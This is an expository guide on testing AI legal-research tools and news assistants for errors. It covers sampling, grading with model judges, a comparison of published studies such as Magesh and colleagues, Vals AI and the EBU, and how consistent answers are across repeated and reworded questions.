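If the firm instead rejects a product only when the whole interval lies above 2 per cent, a product with a true rate of 3 per cent would pass a 200-note test about three times in four. The first rule suits a firm that sends notes out unchecked, and the second may be good enough where a solicitor checks every note. The firm also has to fix the sample size in advance, because if it keeps adding notes until the result looks acceptable, it will eventually get an acceptable result by chance.

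### Rare questions that cost the most

Suppose one tenancy request in ten is about a deadline, and a mistake about a deadline can lose a client's case. A random sample of 200 requests would contain about 20 deadline requests. Two errors among those 20 would give an interval for the error rate of 3 to 30 per cent, which is too wide to act on. The firm can instead draw 100 deadline requests and 100 others.

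With invented results of 12 errors in the deadline group and 3 in the other, the interval for deadlines narrows to between 7 and 20 per cent. Adding the groups together would give 15 errors in 200, or 7.5 per cent, but this overstates the rate in daily use because deadline questions make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the work. The firm corrects for this by weighting each group by its real share:

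0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 12% = 3.9%

The overall error rate will be slightly less precise than 200 purely random notes would give. The firm should report the error rate for deadlines separately in any case, since an average of 3.9 per cent could hide a rate so high that trainees should not use the product for deadlines.

Questions with a false premise should get the same treatment. In an example from Das and colleagues, the user asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did. The system combining BM25 and GPT-5 made no errors on the benchmark's 8 false-premise questions about the GDPR. When a legal expert from outside the project wrote new questions, the same system hallucinated on 8 of the 26 that had false premises (30.8 per cent). The two results are compatible, because zero errors on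 8 questions can't exclude a true error rate of 31 per cent.

All six systems that Das and colleagues tested on the expert's GDPR questions did worse on questions with false premises than on general research questions, so a system's overall error rate depends on the mix of questions. False-premise questions made up over a third of the expert's GDPR questions and about a twentieth of the benchmark's. The GPT-5 system's overall error rate on the expert's set was 22.5 per cent, and reweighting to the benchmark's mix would lower it to between 16 and 17 per cent.

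Das and colleagues also sorted the benchmark's questions by who might ask them: a legal expert, a civil officer or a citizen. Across all systems and both bodies of law, citizens' questions had a lower hallucination rate than experts' in 12 of 16 comparisons, perhaps because they tended to ask for a single fact. The paper nevertheless concludes that experts' questions generally led to fewer hallucinations, which its figures support for some of the weaker systems. On the civil code, BM25 with Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated in 26.2 per cent of answers to experts' questions and 80.0 per cent of answers to citizens'. With GPT-5 in place of Llama, the rates were 11.7 and 2.9 per cent. Because the users were imagined and their questions differed in content as well as wording, a firm can't infer from these results whether its trainees will get worse answers than its partners. It can, however, sample both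 groups' real requests and compare the error rates.

### Samples that flatter the product

A model may do well on a test because its training text included the questions and answers. This is a particular risk for exam bodies, since their past papers and mark schemes are often public. A firm's private files are safer to test with, unless the vendor trains on its customers' requests.

Testing a model on newer material helps show whether it is relying on memory. Epoch tested models on the video game Slay the Spire, which is nearly a decade old, and added a sequel released in 2026 because the researchers worried that the models already knew the original well. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17 per cent of runs at the original's hardest setting and 35 per cent at the sequel's. This suggests that the model wasn't relying only on memory, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier,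 so the comparison can't show how much memory helped. An exam body that compares old papers with unpublished ones needs to match them for difficulty. It should also keep the new questions from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the product to them.

Easy samples are probably a more common problem. Staff who choose test questions by hand may pick those that are quick to grade because the answers are clear, or those they remember the product handling well. Even a carefully checked set can be easier than real work. BM25 with GPT-5 had the lowest answer-level rate of the eight systems on the benchmark's civil code questions, at 8.3 per cent. On the expert's questions about the same code, its rate was 33.8 per cent, and it tied for fourth among the six systems tested. Das and colleagues say that the rankings held up, which is true of the weakest system but not of BM25 with GPT-5.

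### Using a model as the grader

Grading is the largest cost, so it is tempting to give the job to another language model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains why the resulting rate is generally wrong, and how a set of answers that both people and the model have graded can correct it. Let a be the share of sound notes that the model passes, b the share of faulty notes that it catches, and e the true error rate. The share of notes that it flags is then

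f = e × b + (1 − e) × (1 − a)

and solving for the true rate gives

e = (f − (1 − a)) / (a + b − 1)

Suppose the model passes 95 per cent of sound notes and flags 70 per cent of faulty ones. If it flags 8.9 per cent of all notes, the true error rate is 6 per cent. The model would flag 5 per cent of the notes from even a perfect product, which would then fail the firm's 2 per cent limit unless the firm corrected for false flags.

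The correction depends on accurate estimates of a and b. If the firm estimates a from 100 sound notes, of which the model passed 95, the interval for a runs from about 89 to 98 per cent. Across that interval, the formula gives a true error rate anywhere from zero to about 10 per cent. When errors are rare, false alarms on sound notes far outnumber the real errors, and estimating the false alarm rate precisely can take more human grading than the model was supposed to save.

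Such a grader is more useful if people read everything it flags and a random sample of what it passes. Out of 1,000 notes in the same example, the model flags 89, and solicitors confirm that 42 of them are faulty. They then read 200 of the 911 notes it passed and find 4 more errors, which implies about 18 among all 911. The estimated total is about 60 errors, or 6 per cent. The solicitors have read 289 notes, and their estimate is somewhat more precise than if they had picked all 289 at random. Reading only the flagged notes would have missed nearly a third of the errors.

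When two products are compared this way, the grader may also be better at catching one product's mistakes than the other's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to justify applying the same correction to different models, and to report the size of the human-graded set and what the confidence interval covers. When two models are nearly tied, a small remaining bias can reverse their ranking. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason not to have a model grade its own work against the trainees'.

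Manrique and colleagues checked their model grader against experts who scored answers blind, and the two ranked the models in much the same order, with a correlation above 0.88. This supports using the grader to rank models, but it is weaker evidence for the error rates, since a grader that was equally too lenient with every model would produce the same ranking. The rates from Das and colleagues are similarly uncertain because experts had validated the benchmark's questions and reference answers, but not the labels that marked each claim as supported or hallucinated.

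## Reading published tests of legal research tools and news assistants

Testing the tenancy claim would take the firm about 260 hours of lawyers' time, so it makes sense to look first at published tests. Lawyers and editors often quote three studies. Magesh and colleagues, who asked Lexis+ AI about the fictional judge, found hallucinations in 17 to 33 per cent of answers from commercial legal research products. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, published *VLAIR*, which gives four products average scores of 74 to 78 per cent on legal research, against 69 per cent for lawyers. In the same month the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in which journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of AI assistants' answers about the news.

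Each of these figures measures something different, so they don't show that legal products are more reliable than news assistants, or that legal products improved a great deal between the two legal studies. Readers can identify these differences by asking six questions, which apply to any published test.

| Question | Magesh and colleagues | Vals AI | EBU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the questions? | The researchers (202) | Law firms (200) | Broadcasters (30, plus local ones) |
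| What counted against an answer? | Any false statement or false claim of support | Points lost on three scales | A significant issue on any of five criteria |
| Who graded? | The research team | Lawyers and law librarians, blind | The broadcasters' journalists |
| Which version? | March to May 2024 | July 2025 | Free versions, May and June 2025 |
| Who stayed out? | Newer vendors with restricted access | Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis, vLex | Nobody had to opt in |
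| What do people score? | Not measured | 69% | Not measured |

### Where the questions came from

Magesh and colleagues wrote or adapted 162 of their 202 questions and copied the other 40 from a legal benchmark and a bar exam course. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or the date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 had a false premise. The researchers preregistered the list with a public registry before testing the products, so they could not later drop questions that the products answered well.

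The researchers chose hard questions, and they say their rate does not estimate how often lawyers meet hallucinations in practice, since only the vendors know what lawyers ask. A firm therefore can't apply the 17 per cent to its own work. The choice of hard questions does much less to weaken the finding that retrieval had not solved the problem, because the products also hallucinated often on the general research questions.

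The mix of questions can even reverse a finding. Das and colleagues found that their systems did worse on false-premise questions about the GDPR, whereas the products Magesh and colleagues tested were most accurate on false-premise questions. The difference may be due to how easy the premises were to spot. One premise in the Magesh study was that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach a solar panel, which is easier to spot as false than an invented registry requirement.

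The EBU study used 30 core questions that audiences had asked. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48 per cent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The study's overall rate could therefore be too high for a library whose readers mostly ask about settled facts and too low for a newsroom covering a war.

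Each question also began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which few users would type. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Google's Gemini relied on a satirical Radio France sketch and linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information. That would be a bad answer to any version of the question, but the instruction may well have pushed Gemini towards the sketch. An AI company could fairly object that the sourcing results don't apply to people who don't give that instruction.

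For the Vals test, law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss supplied questions typical of private practice, with model answers, and the vendors never saw them. This test is probably the closest of the three to an institution's real work. But Vals AI did part of the research for each product by telling it where to look, for example "Search federal case law to answer this question". Vals AI also allowed no follow-up questions.

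### What counted as an error

Magesh and colleagues called an answer hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support the claim it was cited for. They classed refusals, and correct answers without citations, as incomplete.

Vals AI instead awarded points, with accuracy worth 50 per cent of the score, the quality of cited authorities 40 per cent and presentation 10 per cent. An answer that reached the right conclusion but contained a minor factual error could get 2 of the 3 points for accuracy. If every answer had such an error and got 2 points, the average accuracy score would be 67 per cent, while Magesh and colleagues would report a hallucination rate of 100 per cent.

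The EBU's journalists rated answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding a slant that the source lacked). They could record no issues, some issues or significant issues for each criterion. The 45 per cent figure covers answers with at least one significant issue, and including answers with "some issues" raises it to 81 per cent.

Applying the three sets of rules to the same invented answers shows how far they diverge:

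| Answer | Magesh and colleagues | Vals AI | EBU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right conclusion, one minor factual slip, a valid but second-best source | Hallucinated | 70% | Probably "some issues", so outside the 45% |
| Right in every detail, no sources | Incomplete, not hallucinated | 60% | Can be a significant sourcing issue |
| No answer | Incomplete | 0% | Left out of the results |

The answer in the top row counts as a failure in one study, scores higher than the average lawyer in another and doesn't affect the headline figure in the third.

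How refusals are counted matters most for Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product that searches only the company's own practice guides. It hallucinated on just over one query in six, about as often as Lexis+ AI, but 62 per cent of its answers were incomplete, against 18 per cent for Lexis+ AI. If incomplete answers are left out, nearly half of the rest were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

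Answer length also affects the share of answers with an error, because a longer answer makes more claims and any of them can be false. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which had the highest hallucination rate at 33 per cent, produced answers averaging 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI. The extra claims probably explain some of the difference in their hallucination rates. The errors were still often serious. For example, one Westlaw answer included the false claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do.

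In the Vals results, the legal products' lead over ChatGPT, a general product, depends on how the criteria are weighted. ChatGPT matched the three legal products on accuracy, with 80 per cent. According to LawSites, a legal technology news site, it scored 70 per cent on authorities against their average of 76. This gap accounts for 2.4 points of the overall score. A firm that looks up every authority anyway might give this criterion less weight, and the legal products' lead would then almost disappear.

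Averages can also hide differences between products. In the EBU study, 76 per cent of Gemini's answers had a significant issue, against 37 per cent for Microsoft's Copilot, 36 per cent for ChatGPT and 30 per cent for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34 per cent. Sourcing was the most common type of significant issue, affecting 31 per cent of all answers, but the rate was 72 per cent for Gemini and no more than 24 per cent for any other assistant.

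### Graders and the human comparison

Vals AI had the most careful grading. It removed details that would identify a product, had at least two people score each answer, and sent every score of zero to a third grader. Even so, when ChatGPT did not attempt a question about campaign contribution limits, the graders gave it half a point on average, which Vals AI attributes to "unknown reasons".

In the study by Magesh and colleagues, three people graded the answers, and a fourth regraded 48 of them from the written instructions alone. The grades matched on 41, or 85.4 per cent. The researchers also give Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

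κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score of 0.77 implies that the graders would have agreed on about 37 per cent of the answers by chance alone. The score is good for a task that requires legal judgement, though the graders still disagreed on one answer in seven.

The EBU's average is reliable only if all 22 organisations distinguished "some" from "significant" in the same way. The graders also worked for broadcasters that compete with AI assistants for readers and want regulators to act against the assistants. Their grades may still be right, and the Radio France example would trouble an editor, but a test with outside graders would be more convincing.

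Only Vals AI tested lawyers as well as products. Lawyers from one US firm answered the same questions, using any tool except generative AI, and took about 23 minutes per question. LawSites reports that their accuracy averaged 71 per cent, against about 80 for the products. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* calls the result unsurprising but points out that the lawyers apparently had no strong incentive to keep searching and no supervising partner to send weak answers back.

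The rubric probably lowered the lawyers' scores as well. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations, they gave a short answer based on the statute and one case, and scored 18 per cent. The AI products explained the exceptions at length and scored between 80 and 100 per cent. Vals AI acknowledges that lawyers tend to write succinctly and may have left out elements of the model answers. But the lawyers had fewer zeros than the products. On a California question about selling through an "unlicensed broker", they understood that the asker meant securities and got full marks, while some products answered about real estate.

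The report's figures are not quite consistent. Vals AI states that the products beat the lawyers on 75 per cent of questions, by an average of 31 points, and lost by an average of 9 points where the lawyers did better. If these were averages over the same scores, the overall gap would be about 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but the reported gap is between 5 and 9. Vals AI may have calculated the margins in some other way. Until its method is clear, the overall averages are safer to use than the margins.

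### Companies that stayed out

The Vals legal research test did not include the three largest legal research platforms. LawSites asked the companies why. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis had not opted in and gave no reason. vLex had agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools.

Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw before it publishes results, which tends to raise the published scores. Even if all the products were equally good, some would score badly by chance, and their vendors would have the most reason to withdraw. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer. Neither fact makes the published scores false, but they cover only the vendors that chose not to withdraw.

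Artificial Lawyer considers the usual objections. One is that three months passed between the test and the report, a long time for these products. It calls this fair but notes that every participant was in the same position. Another is that the tasks suited some products better than others. That is hard to accept from a company that sells legal research, since the tasks were legal research. Artificial Lawyer guesses that the big brands have more to lose from a direct comparison. Thomson Reuters does promote independent benchmarking on its website, citing an earlier Vals study that included its CoCounsel product.

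Magesh and colleagues needed access to the tools they tested, but not the vendors' consent. Thomson Reuters sold Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research to law firms but did not make it generally available to researchers, so the first version of the study tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. According to a report carried in TaxProf Blog's *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates On Westlaw AI*, many critics called this comparing apples to oranges. The criticism was fair, and the researchers added AI-Assisted Research in May 2024. It hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

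Both vendors disputed the findings. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests had found a lower rate. That may be true, since a test on everyday requests could easily give a lower rate than one on hard questions. But the company did not publish those tests, so outsiders cannot apply the six questions to them.

### What anyone has measured since

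The most recent answers in the three studies date from July 2025, and vendors have since replaced or updated the products. LLRX points out that Magesh and colleagues tested neither LexisNexis's Protégé nor the August 2025 release of CoCounsel. People still quote the old rates as current. For example, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (June 2026) states in the present tense that legal research systems hallucinate "at rates of 17%-33%".

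The newer products may still have this problem. LLRX describes an April 2026 ruling in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. One case can't establish how often errors occur, but it shows that the rate isn't zero. Thomson Reuters now promotes CoCounsel Legal by citing its trusted content and its adoption by 85 per cent of the 100 largest American law firms, but adoption measures sales rather than accuracy.

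#### Legal research

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 202 questions on the products now sold. A firm could run one itself, because the researchers released the questions and graded answers. The firm would have to treat a good result with caution, since vendors have had more than two years to correct the errors in the released answers.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a new measurement, but it tested a different function of Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, the one that surveys the law of all 50 states. In Lexis+ AI, this function is part of Protégé. The 1,647 yes-or-no questions asked whether a given state has a particular rule on unemployment insurance, and the answer key came from a compilation by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. The researchers also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build.

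| System | Accuracy | Share of existing rules found | Share of "yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |

The two commercial products have similar accuracy but opposite faults. Westlaw AI found nearly every rule but also listed hundreds that did not exist, while Lexis+ AI missed most of the real ones. The figures imply that the right answer was "no" for nearly 60 per cent of the questions, so a product that always answered "no" would have been about as accurate as Westlaw AI. A lawyer could still use Westlaw AI's list as a starting point, if someone then read every statute on it. The list from Lexis+ AI is less useful because checking its entries would not reveal the rules it missed.

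The vendors have better grounds to object here than in the earlier disputes. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut background they gave the other systems. This is a real limit of the product, but it means that the results reflect the quality of the shortened question as well as the quality of the tool. The researchers also tailored STARA's search filters to the question types.

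The answer key was faulty too. It listed ten states with programmes that help unemployed people start a business, but STARA found five more that the government's lawyers had missed. After the researchers corrected such omissions, STARA's accuracy rose from 83 to 92 per cent. They rechecked only STARA's apparent errors, so the 92 per cent is not comparable with the other products' scores. Lexis+ AI, for example, had named two of the five missing states, and both answers were still counted as errors. A fair comparison uses STARA's uncorrected score, which is still at least 19 points higher than the others.

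*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), published in October, tested newer models, though not research products. In the standard version, a model reads a passage from a court opinion and picks which of five holdings the court was citing. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got 88.2 per cent right. Demir then replaced the correct holding with a similar one in 1,670 of the 5,314 items and added the option "none of these". When no holding was correct, Gemini still picked one 38 per cent of the time, and the oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, did so 86 per cent of the time. All six text-generating models were inexpensive and ran with little or no reasoning, so larger models may do better. The result is a good reason to check whether the right answer was always among the choices in any legal benchmark, since in real research it often isn't.

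*From Process to Evidence*, a July 2026 review, found that tests of legal AI cover different tasks and appear slowly while the field changes quickly. A buyer is therefore unlikely to find a recent test of the right product on the right task, and will usually have to settle for one that matches either the product or the task.

#### News and public information

The EBU study contains one repeated measurement. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 per cent in its first round, published in February 2025, to 37 per cent. The assistants probably improved, but the BBC and EBU also revised the questions between the rounds and switched to the free versions of the products, so the 14-point fall is not a reliable measure of how much they improved. Refusals also fell, from 3 per cent of questions to 0.5 per cent, and an assistant that answers more of the hard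 questions has more opportunities to be wrong.

In 2025 the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the October 2025 figures, although the share of people using chatbots for news had risen from 7 to 10 per cent in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's annual survey.

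Two newer tests, published within days of each other in August 2026, have headlines that seem to conflict. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online, and got misinformation from more than one, even after it had published corrections. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots challenged the false premise more often than the search engines did.

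Both findings can be true, since chatbots can repeat falsehoods and still do better than what readers would otherwise use. A library deciding whether to offer a chatbot beside its search page would learn more from that comparison than from the error rate alone. Neither test estimates how often chatbots answer ordinary questions incorrectly, because the testers started from known falsehoods.

In October 2026 Full Fact published a broader test, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first of a planned series. Its staff put 22 civic questions, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support, to leading models every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that there were five models. Full Fact calls the results mixed. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims about the sensitive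 subjects. But some models gave outdated figures as current, and several presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied throughout. The second fault is serious for a council or advice service, because a resident of Cardiff could follow a rule that applies only in England.

These tests cover general chatbots, not an assistant that a library or government department runs on its own documents. A public body that has built one will probably have to test it, but it doesn't have to invent the grading rules. The EBU and BBC published a toolkit with their study, which includes a checklist for a good answer to a news question and a detailed classification of the errors they found. They wrote the toolkit for AI developers, but a library could use the classification to grade its assistant's answers to a sample of readers' questions. It should first remove the categories that matter only to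 broadcasters and decide which faults would count as significant.

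## Testing whether answers hold across repeats and rewordings

The firm asked the product each question only once in its test of 200 tenancy notes, so the test could not show whether a trainee who repeats a question next week, or rewords it, will get the same answer.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured how much models' answers vary when the same question is repeated. They took 500 US federal appeals decisions in which one judge had dissented, condensed each into five paragraphs, and asked three models which party should win. Each model got each question 20 times, with the randomness setting at zero. Claude 3.5 named each party at least once on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. One possible cause is that a provider's servers do the same sums in a different order each time,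 creating tiny rounding differences that can change which word the model picks. The results show that a model can change its answer to an identical question, but they are weak evidence of how often a current product would do so in routine tenancy work, because these were 2024 models and the questions had split the judges.

### Running the test

A simple plan is to ask each of 50 questions five times unchanged, and once in each of five altered versions.

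| Version | Tenancy example | Expected conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The same text in a new session | Same |
| Reworded | "Can the landlord hang on to the deposit?" | Same |
| Facts reordered | The leaving date comes last instead of first | Same |
| Irrelevant detail | The tenant has a new dog at the new address | Same |
| Name or dialect | A different surname, or regional phrasing | Same |
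| Relevant fact changed | The landlord agreed in writing to the early departure | Different, if the law makes it so |

That makes 500 answers, or about 17 hours of work if it takes two minutes to note each conclusion. The bottom row matters because a product that gave every tenant the same reply would pass the tests in all the other rows. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) bases its legal test on this pairing of changes that should alter the outcome with changes that should not.

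Rewording is easy to get wrong. Replacing "tenant" with "lodger", for example, changes the law that applies. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had a model write the new versions and dropped any that shared 80 per cent or more of their words with the original. A model then checked that both versions asked for the same information, and another program checked that each implied the other. People also checked about 1,250 pairs, and agreement that the two questions matched ranged from 92 to 98 per cent. If there are only 50 questions, a solicitor can read them all.

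Tests of a service for the public should include rougher wordings of the questions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) argues that legal benchmarks overstate models' ability because lawyers have already tidied the questions. People without a lawyer tend to bury the important facts in a long story or leave them out. The paper cites research in which models filled in missing facts 41.1 per cent of the time without saying so. Tests of an advice service should therefore include some questions with a vital fact removed, where the right response is to ask for it.

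Some answers will change by chance, so the unchanged repeats serve as a baseline. If a new surname changes the answer to 4 of the 50 questions, and a plain rerun also changes 4, the test gives no evidence that the surname mattered. (*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) uses a similar baseline when it swaps the legal authority in a question.)

Repeating an identical request can make a product look more consistent than it is. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, asked models whether a contract supported, contradicted or did not mention a given statement. For each of 30 contracts, they asked about one statement twelve times with an identical request, and twelve times while varying which other statements the request included and which answers it asked for. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer all twelve times on 29 contracts with the identical request, but on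 only 23 with the varied ones. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the number fell from 30 to 27.

Small tests give only a rough estimate of how consistent a model's answers are. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five recent models gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten reworded pairs, but with ten pairs the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. Even if no verdict changed across 50 pairs, the true rate of change could still be 6 per cent. Finding out whether one group of people does worse than another requires an even larger test.

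Test results can also go out of date when a model is replaced. *Judge AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which models acted as judges and researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant was. This did not affect GPT-4o's decisions, but it did affect those of about half the newer models that could read the full case file. At one setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely to uphold a sympathetic defendant's conviction. A firm that had tested only GPT-4o could have drawn the wrong conclusion about a newer replacement. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), Pan, Hong and Xie recommend retesting whatever a change of model, prompt or tool could affect.

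### Finding errors without an answer key

Writing reference answers was one of the largest costs of the firm's accuracy test, but asking the same question repeatedly can expose some errors without them. If a question has one right answer, and the product answers "yes" three times and "no" twice, at least two of the five answers are wrong, whatever the law is. In general, if the most common conclusion for such a question appears m times in k answers, at least k − m answers are wrong.

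Suppose the firm asks 200 questions five times each. The product is unanimous on 180, splits four to one on 12, and splits three to two on 8. The smallest possible number of wrong answers is

12 × 1 + 8 × 2 = 28

out of 1,000, or 2.8 per cent. The firm would have good reason to doubt the 2 per cent claim before anyone had written a reference answer. The true figure could be much higher, because the calculation counts every unanimous answer as right.

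Repeats can also reveal omissions. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a tax-law expert compared two runs of a model that listed the legal issues in a set of judgments. One run listed 78 issues and the other 83, but only 63 appeared in both. Some of the issues that appeared in only one run may have been spurious, but a lawyer who saw only one list would not have known there were others to check.

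If another model compares the answers, a person should confirm any contradiction that affects a decision. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that models used as graders change some of their verdicts between reruns, even when the version stays fixed.

### Occasional failures and permanent ones

Researchers call the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in k tries pass@k, and the share that it gets right every time pass^k. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

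pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A product that is right on 97 per cent of tries would get all five tries right on 0.97⁵, or 86 per cent, of questions. But suppose it always fails on the same 3 per cent of questions and never on the rest. It would still be right on 97 per cent of tries, and it would now get all five right on 97 per cent of questions. A test that asks each question once cannot tell these products apart. Asking 200 questions five times can:

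| Right answers out of five | Questions, if failures are independent | Questions, if the same ones always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 172 | 194 |
| 4 | About 27 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 6 |

Each product gives about 30 wrong answers in 1,000. Real products fall somewhere between the two columns, so a product that averages 97 per cent could succeed five times in a row anywhere from 86 to 97 per cent of the time.

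If the failures are occasional, the firm can ask several times and have a solicitor look wherever the answers differ. If the failures are also independent, taking the majority of five answers would be right on more than 99.9 per cent of questions. If the failures are permanent, asking again wastes money, and the firm needs to read the six failed questions and find out what they have in common. Perhaps they all concern a statute missing from the product's search collection, which the vendor could add. Otherwise, the firm can tell trainees not to use the product for that subject.

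Zhang and colleagues found that majority voting barely helped when tested on real answers. Taking the majority of three identical requests tripled the cost but changed accuracy by no more than 0.41 percentage points in either direction for any of four systems, because too many of the errors recurred every time. On a further 93 contracts, 61 per cent of Gemini 3.5 Flash's wrong or missing answers came from questions on which it gave the same wrong answer all twelve times. For Claude Sonnet 5 the share was 42 per cent.

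Buying a second product as a check has a similar weakness. If two products each fail on 2 per cent of questions and their failures are independent, both will fail on only 0.04 per cent. But two legal products may well use the same model, and Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents based on the same model often failed together. The 0.04 per cent figure would not hold for such products.

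### Measures of reliability and stated confidence

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Five of them suit an institution that tests a product by asking it questions.

| Measure | Calculation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | (2p − 1)² for each task, then the average | 1 if a task always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time |
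| Prompt robustness | Accuracy on reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1 | 1 if rewording does not lower accuracy |
| Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, among answers with similar confidence | 1 if answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time |
| Discrimination | Share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one has the higher confidence | 0.5 is chance |
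| Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 | 1 if confidence is total and always justified |

The formula for consistency comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which is never larger than 0.25. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

For the product whose failures are independent, p is 0.97 on every question and the score is 0.94², or about 0.88. The product that always fails on the same questions scores a perfect 1. The score therefore does not measure accuracy, and a firm should never rely on it alone.

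Prompt robustness compares two averages, so answers that rewording corrects can cancel out answers that it spoils. Faghih and colleagues found that rewording usually moved average accuracy by no more than 5 points. Yet for some models, the usual grade across all the wordings differed from the grade for the original wording on more than a fifth of questions. Their models were mostly old, but Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model. It got 75 of 90 answers right under each of two request formats, although seven answers changed. Counting changed answers directly is better than comparing averages.

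Rabanser and colleagues applied their measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser. Each model attempted 165 general research tasks and 26 customer service tasks, repeating every task five times. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. All the models had low outcome consistency. Most coped well with technical faults such as a failed search, but sensitivity to rewording varied widely. Small differences have more chances to grow in long tasks, so a single tenancy question would probably produce steadier results.

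Each model also rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on the customer service tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on the customer service tasks, most models' confidence ratings were no better than chance for picking out which answers to trust.

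For a firm deciding which notes to check, discrimination matters more than calibration. Suppose 6 per cent of a product's notes are faulty and it states 94 per cent confidence in every one. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the firm choose which notes to read. The product would still get a Brier score of 0.94, because that score rises with accuracy even when the confidence is uninformative. Rabanser and colleagues summarise predictability with the Brier score alone, so a buyer should ask for the discrimination figure as well.

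The firm can test this on its 200 graded notes by asking for a confidence rating after each one. If the ratings are unrelated to whether a note is faulty, about 3 of the 12 faulty notes will be among the 50 with the lowest confidence. If 10 of the 12 are, the ratings could help a partner decide what to read first.

### Simple questions, asked sixteen times

The most recent evidence on consistency comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google researchers published in November. The exam has 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, then calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, 16 right answers in all.

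The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when all 16 answers to a question had to be right. If the tries had been independent, that figure would have been about 60 per cent, so many of the failures must have been on the same questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, got 97.9 per cent of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5 per cent right all four times, so almost all its failures were on questions it got wrong every time.

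This is hard to reconcile with Kelly and colleagues' conclusion that leading models rarely fail for lack of ability. They point out that the top models got at least one answer right in nearly every group, but a model can do that while failing another question in the group on every run. Across all 18 models, they attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model failed on every run and half to variation between runs.

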